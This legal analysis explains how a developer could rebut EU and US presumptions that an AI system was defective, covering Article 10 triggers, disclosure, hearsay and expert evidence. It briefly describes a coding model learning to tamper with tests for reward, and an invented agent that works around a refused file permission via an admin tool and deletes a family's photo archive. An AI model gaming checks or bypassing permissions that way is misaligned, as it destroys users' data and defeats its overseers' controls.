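# What evidence could rebut a presumption that an AI system was defective

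## What a presumption of defect is and when one arises

A presumption of defect is a rule under which a court treats a product as defective once the injured person has proved some other fact, unless the manufacturer brings enough evidence to overturn that conclusion. Courts have long used such rules in cases about exploding bottles and failing brakes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a law on liability for defective products (from here on, the Directive), extends them to software and artificial intelligence, and member states must have it in their national law by 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, the company that builds an AI system (the developer) is liable for harm from a defect even if it took every care. The injured person who sues (the claimant) must still prove the defect and its link to the harm, which can be close to impossible for someone outside the company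 when the product is an AI system. The presumptions ease that burden, which raises the question of what evidence a developer could use to overturn one when the harm came from behaviour that nobody designed.

### How a model comes to do things nobody specified

Most of the AI systems in question are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (the weights) that are set by training rather than by hand. To train a language model, the developer has it repeatedly predict the next word in a vast body of text. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The developer then trains the model further on examples of the conduct it wants, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores.

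No one writes down what an AI model will do in a particular situation. The developer chooses the data, the scoring and the instructions, and training finds a set of weights that does well on them. Many other sets would have done equally well, and they can behave differently on inputs that never came up in training. The scoring can also reward the wrong thing. For example, a coding model that earns points when its program passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. A model's output also depends on the user's wording, the other software around the model and some randomness in how it picks each word, so a model that almost always behaves well can still occasionally behave badly. Behaviour that arises from training or use in this way, without anyone having designed or specified it, is called emergent behaviour. An engineer can often find the faulty line of code when a conventional program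 fails, but a trained network has no such line. This makes it harder for the claimant to prove a defect and, later, for the developer to prove that there was none.

### Burdens and presumptions

The burden of proof determines which party loses a civil case when the judge remains unsure. The party that bears it must convince the court of a fact to the standard the law sets. In American civil cases that standard is usually "more likely than not", while many European courts require a high degree of probability. The burden of production is a smaller duty to present enough evidence on a point that a reasonable court could find for that party.

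A presumption can shift either the burden of production or the burden of proof. Suppose a court presumes that an AI system was defective, and the developer offers credible evidence that it was not. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the developer has met that burden, and the claimant must again persuade the court. If the presumption shifted the burden of proof, the developer must persuade the court, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Both kinds of presumption are stronger than an inference, which is a conclusion that a court or jury may, but need not, draw from the facts.

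### What counts as a defective product

Article 4 of the Directive settles a decades-long dispute among lawyers by including software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 mentions AI systems by name (recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles; they guide interpretation but are not binding). Software counts however it reaches the user, so a chatbot on the developer's servers is a product, just like a program on a phone. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is excluded only if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity.

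Information, however, is not a product, and recital 13 gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view under the old law in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), where it held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A chatbot's harmful answer is hard to classify because the answer is information but the program that generated it is a product, and the recital states that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has ruled on this under the Directive, and developers have a strong incentive to argue that the answer was mere information.

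Article 6 covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can be injured persons. A family whose photo archive an AI agent erased may therefore have a claim, though not for material loss if they can restore the files from a backup for free. A company whose production database the agent erased has no claim under this law. According to recital 24, pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so the law leaves out much of the harm that people commonly fear from AI.

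Article 7 calls a product defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Expectations are judged by what the public at large is entitled to expect, not by what the particular victim hoped for or the developer intended. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by inattention or by the way children behave. Under recital 31, a developer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. A better version released later does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so a developer can patch its model after an accident without conceding the case, although the court may consider a recall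 or similar safety measure.

The most important passage on emergent behaviour is in recital 32, under which a manufacturer that builds "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" into its product should still be liable for the resulting harm. Arguing that nobody designed the system to behave that way is therefore not a sufficient defence on its own. The argument may even help the claimant, because the public may expect developers to build systems that do not develop hazardous behaviour.

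Article 10(1) keeps the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant, who must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them to the national standard.

### When a court presumes the defect or its effect

Article 10 then lists the situations in which the court must presume one of these elements. The wording is "shall", so a judge who finds the conditions met cannot decline to apply the presumption.

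Under Article 10(2)(a), a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a claimant has made a plausible case and asked for it. A developer would face this presumption if it refused to hand over the record of a session in which its chatbot urged a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to comply with disclosure. Because it depends on the developer's conduct in the lawsuit and not on how the system behaved, it would apply even if the system was safe.

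Breach of a mandatory safety requirement also raises the presumption under Article 10(2)(b), provided that the requirement is intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. For example, if a robot lawnmower with AI vision lacks a legally required stop function and injures a child, the missing function is enough to raise the presumption, and the claimant need not show what went wrong inside the vision model. Recital 46 extends this to products without the logging equipment that EU or national law requires. This matters for AI because the log may be the only record of what happened.

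Under Article 10(2)(c), a product is presumed defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI counterpart would be a household agent that wipes the whole drive when told to sort holiday pictures. Much emergent behaviour will be less clear-cut. When a chatbot gives a fluent but dangerous answer about combining two drugs, it is, in an engineer's sense, generating text as it always does, and its developer will argue that nothing malfunctioned. The recital also ties the rule to circumstances in which the defect's existence is "undisputed", which suggests a narrow reading. A developer would then mostly contest whether the malfunction was obvious, since little would be left to rebut once that was established.

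Under Article 10(3), once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If a driver-assistance system is shown to miss pedestrians at dusk, and the car hits one at dusk, the claimant need not prove that the failure caused the collision. According to recital 47, what is typical depends primarily on similar cases, which may not exist for new kinds of AI harm. It is also unclear whether a defect that the court has merely presumed under Article 10(2) counts as "established" here. If it does, a developer that withholds its logs could lose on both defect and causation.

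Article 10(4) seems made for AI. It applies where, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. A diabetic whose AI dosing app recommended a dangerous amount of insulin might show this with the app's messages and other users' reports of the same error, without explaining how the network produced it.

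Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a causal link that would require the claimant "to explain the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of a complex link. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but need not prove it. The claimant also need not describe the system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish, since anyone who could do so would hardly need the presumption.

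The threshold of likelihood is lower than the usual standard of proof. Recital 48 justifies it by the manufacturer's expert knowledge, but disclaims any reversal of the burden of proof. Nobody yet knows how far below the usual standard "likely" lies. The developer can dispute each element, including whether the difficulties were excessive. Disclosing complete and readable records gives the claimant evidence to use against the developer, but it may also let the developer argue that proof was no longer excessively difficult. If that argument succeeds, the ordinary burden of Article 10(1) returns.

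Article 10(5) gives the defendant the right to rebut each of these presumptions. That right is separate from the defences in Article 11, under which a developer can avoid liability even if its product was defective.

### The law in December 2026

No court has yet applied any of this. Article 2 originally covered products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products that reached it before that date, so neither directive covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself. A corrigendum has since changed the starting point to "after 8 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which had no presumptions like those in Article 10.

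Most AI systems change after release, however, and a later change can bring an old system under the new rules. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), any substantial modification or update after the date may do this. The Directive itself is narrower on updates. Under Recital 40, an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts only if it substantially modifies the product, which is then treated as made available at the time of the change. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change must meet two conditions in Article 4(18) to be substantial. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. A routine security patch would not qualify. Replacing the model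 behind a chatbot with one that can operate the user's computer might well qualify, unless the developer had foreseen that change in its original assessment. Developers write these assessments themselves, so a broadly worded one could keep later changes under the old law.

A directive also needs national legislation before it takes full effect in court. In general, a claimant cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Where a state is late, its judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three states that had completed their legislation. Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. Covington (2025), a law firm's overview updated in August 2026, lists the same three. Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken only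 first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

Germany has since joined the states that are ready. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, reports that the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria closed the consultation on a ministry draft on 12 November but had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments under the German law will show when a software error supports a claim.

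Member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's unless it expressly allows them to. But Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants there to reach the Article 10(4) presumption. The Directive does not expressly permit this difference, and courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. Until they do, the same accident with the same AI system could raise a presumption in Finland but not in Germany.

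In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with fault-based claims that fall outside the rules on defective products. It included a presumption that a defendant's proven fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Someone unlawfully refused a loan by an AI system must therefore rely on national fault rules or discrimination law, without a harmonised presumption that the defendant's fault caused the refusal.

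The withdrawal remains in dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new AI liability legislation in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted an act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act, the EU's general regulation of AI, already supplies a full rulebook. But the Act does little directly for an injured person, because it mostly imposes duties on companies and gives regulators the means to enforce them, and it contains no right to compensation. In a damages case, it is mainly useful through the Directive, under which breach of a mandatory safety requirement raises the presumption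 in Article 10(2)(b).

Much of that route is closed for now because the AI Act's strictest duties do not yet apply. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or the safety of machinery, and include risk management, automatic logging, accuracy and human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, a claimant cannot rely on a breach of them. The lack of a log in a high-risk system, which recital 46 would otherwise turn into a presumed defect, raises no presumption unless another law requires the log. Rules on machinery, medical devices and general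 product safety still apply, so the gap is widest for pure software. For now, claimants in pure software cases will rely on obvious malfunction and, above all, on Article 10(4).

### The United States

American law has no general presumption that an AI system was defective. Product liability there is mostly state law, and the nearest equivalent is the malfunction doctrine. Its best-known statement is section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow but need not. Under section 3, a jury may infer that a defect existed at the time of sale and caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and, in the particular case, did not result solely from other causes. For example, the doctrine fits a case in which a new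 car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer.

The doctrine grew out of an older negligence rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under that rule, the claimant shows that accidents of this type do not ordinarily happen without negligence and that the negligence was likely the defendant's, traditionally because the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. In most states, both rules create only an inference, which a jury can reject even if the defendant offers nothing in reply. Both also rely on common experience of how accidents happen, such as jurors' knowledge that sound brakes do not fail on the first day. Jurors have no such knowledge of how often a sound language model gives a dangerous answer, or of whether a model that errs at a low and steady rate should be called sound at all.

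In civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes a true presumption weak. The party it operates against must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that had it originally. A developer under this rule would therefore need only credible contrary evidence. Rule 301 will seldom govern a product case, however, because Rule 302 leaves the effect of a presumption to state law where state law supplies the claim or defence. States differ on that effect. California's Evidence Code has some presumptions that shift only the burden of producing evidence and others that shift the burden of proof.

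These rules can help a plaintiff only if the AI system counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had used it heavily. In May 2025 a federal district judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. Recital 13 draws a similar line between software and information. This early trial court ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed it.

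Reform proposals disagree about which side a presumption should favor. Hiller and Sewell propose a presumption of AI malfunction, under which a court would assume that the system had failed unless the defendant showed otherwise. Maryland's House Bill 712, as introduced, would have a court presume that there was no defect once the developer had documented its testing. When nobody can explain what the model did, the loss would fall on the developer under Hiller and Sewell's proposal and on the injured person under the Maryland bill.

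The bill has partial precedents, such as a Colorado statute that presumes a product free of defect if it met the applicable government codes and standards at the time of sale. A public body wrote those standards, whereas a developer documenting its testing may choose the tests, run them and write the report. A presumption based on that report is only as reliable as the tests. Even thorough tests could miss the emergent behaviour that caused the harm, and the plaintiff would then have to prove a defect that the developer's engineers had looked for and failed to find.

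## Deciding what to prove and how strong the proof must be

Article 10(5) gives a developer the right to rebut every presumption, but the European Union's lawmakers did not define what counts as a rebuttal or how convincing it must be. A developer's lawyers therefore have to start by working out what they could prove that would defeat the presumption they face. The claim that the system was safe is usually too broad to prove, and a narrower claim works better against some of the presumptions.

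The archive case is an invented example. In March 2027, a company starts selling private users in the EU an AI agent that operates their computers. A customer in Germany tells it to tidy a full disk. The agent tries to delete a large folder, but the operating system refuses permission. The agent then finds a maintenance program that runs with administrator rights and uses it to delete the folder, which held twenty years of family photographs and videos with no backup. A recovery firm charges €2,000 and recovers almost nothing. Nobody at the company told the agent to work around a refused permission, and its engineers had never seen it do so. Because the files were private, their destruction is a kind of damage that the Directive covers.

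### What would defeat each presumption

A developer can dispute either the fact that the claimant has to prove, such as an obvious malfunction, or the defect that the court presumes from that fact. Disputing the fact is usually easier, because the developer only needs to leave the court in doubt. If that fails, the developer has to disprove the defect, perhaps to a much higher standard.

| Trigger | What to show | Best kind of evidence | What will not do |
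|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose evidence, Art. 10(2)(a) | The developer has produced the evidence or never had it; failing that, the system was not defective | The complete incident log and a record of who has handled it | A summary written for the lawsuit |
| Breach of a safety rule, Art. 10(2)(b) | The system complied, the rule guards against a different risk, or the system was safe despite the breach | Compliance records for the version in use; tests of the feature that the rule concerns | A certificate for an earlier version |
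| Obvious malfunction, Art. 10(2)(c) | The system did what the public may expect, or the use was not reasonably foreseeable | The incident log, with the user's instructions and settings | Proof that nobody designed the behaviour |
| Damage typical of the defect, Art. 10(3) | Something else caused the damage, or the defect does not typically cause such damage | The incident log and a forensic examination of the device | A low average failure rate |
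| Excessive difficulty and a likely defect or causal link, Art. 10(4) | The claimant can prove the point in the ordinary way, or the defect or link is not likely | Readable disclosure; tests that recreate the conditions of the incident | The argument that nobody can explain the model |

The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that never recorded the session has not withheld evidence. But under recital 42, the developer may have to compile scattered data into a new document. The government bill behind the new German law, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), ties the presumption to disobeying a court order, which gives the developer a clear warning. Whether late disclosure lifts the presumption is less clear. The stated purpose of encouraging disclosure suggests that it should, at least while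 the claimant can still use the material.

Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, a doctrinal study, distinguishes three situations involving breach of a safety rule. If the breach itself makes the product unsafe, the product is defective under Article 7(1), so there is no presumption to rebut. If the developer broke a mandatory rule aimed at the relevant risk, but the breach does not in itself show that the product was unsafe, the court presumes a defect and the developer can rebut that presumption. Any other relevant safety requirement is one factor among several in the court's overall assessment.

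On this reading, the developer can rebut the presumption only where a system can be safe despite the breach. Suppose a law required agents to ask for confirmation before deleting files. An agent that never asked would be unsafe because of the breach, and further evidence would hardly help. If the agent asked but the developer had failed to document the feature as the law required, tests showing that the feature worked would be good evidence against the presumption. The developer can also argue that the rule was meant to prevent a different kind of harm. For example, a cybersecurity rule meant to keep intruders out of a computer may not be aimed at deletion by the owner's own agent.

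In the archive case, the family would probably plead an obvious malfunction and, in the alternative, Article 10(4). The developer could defeat the first plea if the log showed that the customer had told the agent to delete everything older than five years by any available means. Without such an instruction, the developer would have to argue that working around a refusal is behaviour the public may expect from a tidying tool, and few judges are likely to accept that.

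The developer may argue against applying Article 10(4) on the ground that it has disclosed so much that proof is no longer excessively difficult. Research at the European Commission suggests that this argument will seldom be convincing. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) examines invented accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and educational robots. It assumes that the defendant cooperates by handing over its documentation, training data and logs, but concludes that an expert would still have enough difficulty proving a fault or defect to justify easing the victim's burden of proof. The difficulty comes partly from the opacity of these systems and their reliance on statistical patterns that can fail when conditions change. The same features will make it hard for the developer's experts to prove that there was no defect.

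### Proof of the contrary or mere doubt

Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence in the archive case, the judge thinks the agent was somewhat more likely than not to have been safe, but is far from sure. The developer wins if it only had to make the court doubt that the agent was defective, but loses if it had to prove that it was not defective.

German law contains both standards. Section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows a party to rebut a statutory presumption by proving the contrary. The party must convince the judge that the presumed fact is false, to the same demanding standard that a claimant normally has to meet. German judges also draw weaker presumptions from experience of how events typically unfold. A party can defeat one of these just by establishing facts that make a different course of events a serious possibility.

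The Directive's recitals can support either standard. Recital 46 calls the presumptions "rebuttable presumptions of fact", which sounds like the weaker kind to a German lawyer. But lawmakers wrote it for 27 legal systems with different vocabularies, and Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect rather than allowing them to infer one. Recital 48 also mentions the aim of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Developers will often quote that phrase, although it concerns only the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult.

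The German government chose the stricter reading in its notes to the Bundestag bill. It said the new law did not need to state the right of rebuttal because general procedural law already provides it, and cited section 292. However, it described the rule for Article 10(4) as a rule on the standard of proof, not a statutory presumption.

This distinction could decide cases. If Article 10(4) only lowers the standard, the judge weighs all the evidence once and asks whether a defect is likely. The developer wins by making it unlikely and never has to prove the contrary. If Article 10(4) creates a true presumption, the claimant might first show that a defect is likely, and the developer would then have to disprove it fully. Article 10(4) supports a single weighing, since it requires the court to take into account "all the relevant circumstances of the case". But Article 10(5) expressly grants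 a right to rebut this presumption too, and little would be left to rebut if the court had already weighed everything. The German notes do not resolve the tension, because they cite section 292 for both the lowered standard and the true presumptions.

Rimkutė also distinguishes between the triggers. In her view, withholding evidence shifts the burden of proof, so any remaining doubt counts against the developer. Like the German government, she describes Article 10(4) as a lowered standard. She groups breach of a safety rule, obvious malfunction and typical damage as presumptions from "prima facie" evidence, which lets a court treat a fact as proven at first sight. In many legal systems a party can overcome such evidence by raising serious doubt, so her grouping could support a lighter standard for rebutting these three presumptions.

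Practising lawyers expect the rules to be hard on developers. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, an overview by the law firm Bird & Bird, says they "effectively shift the burden of proof" and require defendants to show that the product was not defective or did not cause the damage. The German Bar Association (DAV) called the presumptions a grave change to German civil law and procedure. It also noted that full harmonisation left the national legislature little room and that the draft copied some of the Directive's undefined terms word for word.

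The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the new presumptions, but it set limits on similar reasoning under the 1985 directive. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017), a Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. His family relied on the timing, the lack of any family history of the disease and the number of similar reports. The Court held that a national judge may find a defect and a causal link on such evidence if it is serious, specific and consistent. A defective product must still appear to be the most plausible explanation after the judge has considered the producer's evidence. But national law may not treat causation as established automatically whenever certain predetermined facts are present, because that would in effect reverse the burden of proof.

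*Sanofi Pasteur* helps a developer most under Article 10(4), where recital 48 echoes the Court's concern about reversing the burden of proof. The developer can argue that a judge must keep an open mind until both sides have been heard, and that a more plausible explanation defeats the claim. The judgment helps much less under Article 10(2), because the Court was limiting what national judges could do under a directive without presumptions, whereas the new Directive itself requires courts to presume a defect once certain facts are shown. Bird & Bird trace the new presumptions to the same French case law on inferences, which suggests that lawmakers wanted to build on that practice rather than restrain it.

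The Directive leaves the claimant's standard of proof to national law, and national courts may also apply national law to the developer's standard until the Court of Justice decides otherwise. The same evidence could therefore rebut a presumption in one member state and fail in another. A developer that sells across the EU should prepare to provide full proof of the contrary, and argue for the lighter standard as a fallback.

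### Arguments that are closed or nearly closed

Some of the most natural replies to a claim have little or no chance under the Directive. One is that the model did it on its own, which recital 32 rules out as a sufficient defence. In the archive case, proof that nobody taught the agent to circumvent permissions would merely explain how the defect arose. (The development risk defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered, is a separate matter.)

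A developer can also argue that the defect arose after release. Under Article 11(1)(c), it need only prove it "probable" that the defect did not exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11(2) rules out this defence where the defect is due to software, an update, a missing safety update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control of the product. The defence is therefore almost useless for a model that runs on the developer's servers or updates itself. For example, if an update made a safe agent unsafe, the developer remains liable.

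In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) explains that liability follows control. When software steers instead of a driver, control of the risk moves to the company that made the software, and the law has to follow. By the same principle, the defence may survive where the manufacturer lacked control. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's add-on merely by making it technically possible to connect one. If the customer had installed an unauthorised add-on that taught the agent to use the maintenance program, the developer could argue that the cause lay outside its control.

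German law may be harsher on this point. As introduced, the bill withdraws the defence if the manufacturer kept control over the product and the defect is due to software. It does not expressly require that the software was also within the manufacturer's control. Read literally, the bill could cover the unauthorised add-on. The Directive does not allow stricter national rules here, so a German court would have good reason to read that requirement into the text.

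A warning is rarely enough either, because of recital 31. A line in the manual stating that the agent "may occasionally delete files" would not excuse the loss of the archive. Under Article 15, terms of use cannot exclude liability to the injured person. Obeying the law is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. Compliance can rebut a presumption that rests on a breach, but it is only one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether the system was defective.

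### Whether a rare failure is a defect

A developer may accept that its agent caused the loss but still deny that the agent was defective. Suppose the agent works around a refused permission once in a million tasks. No useful software is perfect, and the Directive requires only the safety that people are entitled to expect. At 50 million tasks a month, however, this would happen to about 50 users a month.

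The leading judgment on uncertain failures is *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, 2015). A pacemaker manufacturer found that a sealing component could degrade and make the devices fail without warning. Doctors replaced two patients' pacemakers, and the old ones were destroyed before anyone examined them, so nobody could prove that those particular devices had the fault. The Court of Justice held that a product may be defective if it belongs to a group or production series with a potential defect, even if nobody has shown the defect in that particular product. It relied on the patients' vulnerability and the devices' abnormal potential for damage.

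Recital 30 now contains a version of this rule, but it refers to a series in which a product is "already proven to be defective", whereas the Court accepted a potential defect. The rule fits AI models unusually well because every copy of a model version has the same weights, while pacemakers from one series can differ in how well a worker sealed them. If the agent circumvented a refusal on another user's computer, the family can argue that their copy had the same tendency. The developer can still point to differences in settings, connected software or instructions.

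In *Boston Scientific*, the Court tied its high expectations of pacemakers to their function of keeping users alive, so the case does not make every small risk a defect. Rimkutė points out that expectations also vary with the type of flaw. Consumers may expect almost complete conformity with a sound design, so a safety-relevant production error will generally make a product defective. Design flaws call for a closer look at the circumstances. Emergent behaviour fits neither type neatly. The developer will treat it as a design question, where a low failure rate helps its case. The claimant will compare the agent with its published specification and argue that any dangerous departure from it is like a production error.

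An existing safer design cannot prove a defect on its own, but Rimkutė thinks it may support other evidence. In the archive case, such a design would count against the developer if a simple block on permanent deletion after a refused permission would have saved the files. A low failure rate is better evidence when the errors are minor and reversible, such as misfiling a document. When the harm is permanent and a simple safeguard was available, the developer needs to show more than that failures are rare.

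### A measure for evidence that the developer controls

Most of the evidence for the defence will come from the developer's own staff and computers. A favourable test result then raises two doubts: the test may have been too weak to reveal the defect, and the developer may have chosen which results the court sees. A short formula combines them. Let b be the chance that a defective system would pass the test, and q the chance that a bad result would never reach the court and a good one would appear in its place. When the developer presents a pass, the odds that the system was defective are multiplied by

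b + (1 − b)q

The first term covers defective systems that pass, and the second covers defective systems that fail (with probability 1 − b) but whose failure stays hidden. The formula applies Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes for simplicity that a sound system always passes.

Suppose the court is initially 70% sure that the system was defective, which is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. The test would miss a defect one time in ten, so b = 0.1. If no bad result could be hidden, q = 0 and the multiplier is 0.1. The odds fall to 0.233, which is a probability of about 19%. If there is a 30% chance that a bad result would be hidden, q = 0.3 and the multiplier rises to 0.37, so the probability falls only to about 46%.

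The multiplier can never be smaller than q, however good the test is. With q at 0.3, a test that misses only one defect in a hundred lowers the probability from 46% to about 42%. Halving q to 0.15 with the original test lowers it from 46% to about 35%. Once a test is reasonably good, a developer may therefore gain more by letting an outsider run it and keep all the results than by making it stricter. Ten favourable reports from one department are also not ten times as strong as one, because the same decision to hold back bad news could have shaped them all.

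Whether a test is strong enough also depends on the standard of proof, which is disputed. If the developer only has to bring the probability of a defect below 50%, the test with b = 0.1 is enough as long as q is below about 0.37. If "full proof" meant being 90% sure that there was no defect, the multiplier would have to be below 0.05, which the same test could not achieve even with q = 0.

The formula separates two questions that a long technical report can blur. If the developer in the archive case presents 1,000 clean test runs, the family's lawyers should ask how likely those runs were to expose an agent that circumvents permissions. They should also ask how many other runs the developer made and who decided which ones to show the court. The formula does not describe how courts decide, because judges do not put a figure on b or q, the 70% starting point is arbitrary, and a presumption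 requires a court to treat a fact as true whatever probability the judge would privately give it.

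## What courts admit and how the other side can check it

A developer can rebut a presumption of defect only with evidence that reaches the court, and that evidence carries more weight if the other side could test it. Rules on disclosure, admissibility and privilege govern what reaches the court and what the other side can test. They also affect how likely a bad result is to stay hidden, and the more likely that is, the less even a strict test can prove.

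### Disclosure in Europe and discovery in the United States

Under Article 9 of the European Union's Directive, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once claimants have presented facts and evidence that make their claim plausible. The family in the archive case could probably make their claim plausible with the instruction they typed, the agent's messages and the recovery firm's report. The developer would then probably have to disclose the log of the session and any earlier tests with refused permissions. A court would probably reject a demand for every email about the agent, because recital 42 is meant to prevent non-specific searches for irrelevant material.

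A court can order disclosure even when the evidence contains trade secrets. It weighs those secrets when deciding what disclosure is proportionate, and it can protect them, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require the developer to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. An agent's raw log may contain thousands of lines of commands and model output, so a judge might order an annotated timeline. But the developer would choose what goes into it, so the family should ask for the raw log as well.

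The developer can also obtain evidence from the family if it shows it needs the evidence to counter the claim. It might ask for a copy of the disk or a list of the other programs on the computer. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This matters if the agent runs on another company's model, because that company may hold the only records of similar failures.

American discovery is broader. A plaintiff's complaint must be plausible, but it needs no evidence. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can then demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The parties mostly exchange it without a court order, and they can question each other's employees under oath. A plaintiff may find a message in which an engineer reported the same failure months earlier. A European claimant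 who did not know of the message might never ask for it. However, a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1782, allows an American court to order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, so the family might obtain such messages from a developer based in California.

### A company's own records before an American jury

In the United States, a judge decides whether the jury may see a document. Judges usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true, because the other side cannot cross-examine its author. If a developer offers its own safety report to prove that its agent was safe, the report is hearsay. If the plaintiff offers the same report against the developer, it is not hearsay, because Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts an opposing party's statements. The plaintiff can therefore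 put the report's admissions before the jury more easily than the developer can put its assurances there, although Rule 106 lets the developer add passages that the jury should in fairness consider with the admissions.

The main hearsay exception available to the developer is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. The record must have been made at or near the time of the event by someone with knowledge of it, as a regular practice of the business. The judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that it is untrustworthy.

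*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) limits the exception. Two days after a fatal collision at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway official and a state investigator. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The Supreme Court excluded it because the "primary utility" of such statements "is in litigating, not in railroading", even if the company took them routinely.

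By the same reasoning, results from tests the developer runs before every release are probably business records, while a report it commissions after receiving the family's claim probably is not. An internal review that follows every serious incident is harder to classify, because it helps the developer both fix the product and prepare for a lawsuit. A developer that wants to use its evaluation logs in court should therefore create them as part of ordinary engineering, before anyone complains.

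Courts generally do not treat automatic logs as hearsay, because no person made a statement. The developer must still authenticate the log, which it can do under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability. An authentic log can still omit much of what the agent did.

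### Expert testimony and Rule 707

Most evidence about a model's behaviour will reach an American jury through an expert. Under Rule 702, the party that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge may ask about a method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In 1995, after the case returned to the appeals court, the judges gave particular weight to whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit.

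Suppose an expert runs the agent on 1,000 tidying tasks and concludes that it does not work around refused permissions. If the operating system never refused a permission during those tasks, the judge could exclude the conclusion because the data do not support it. The expert may rely on inadmissible company data if experts in the field would reasonably do so, but may not simply read the company's report to the jury.

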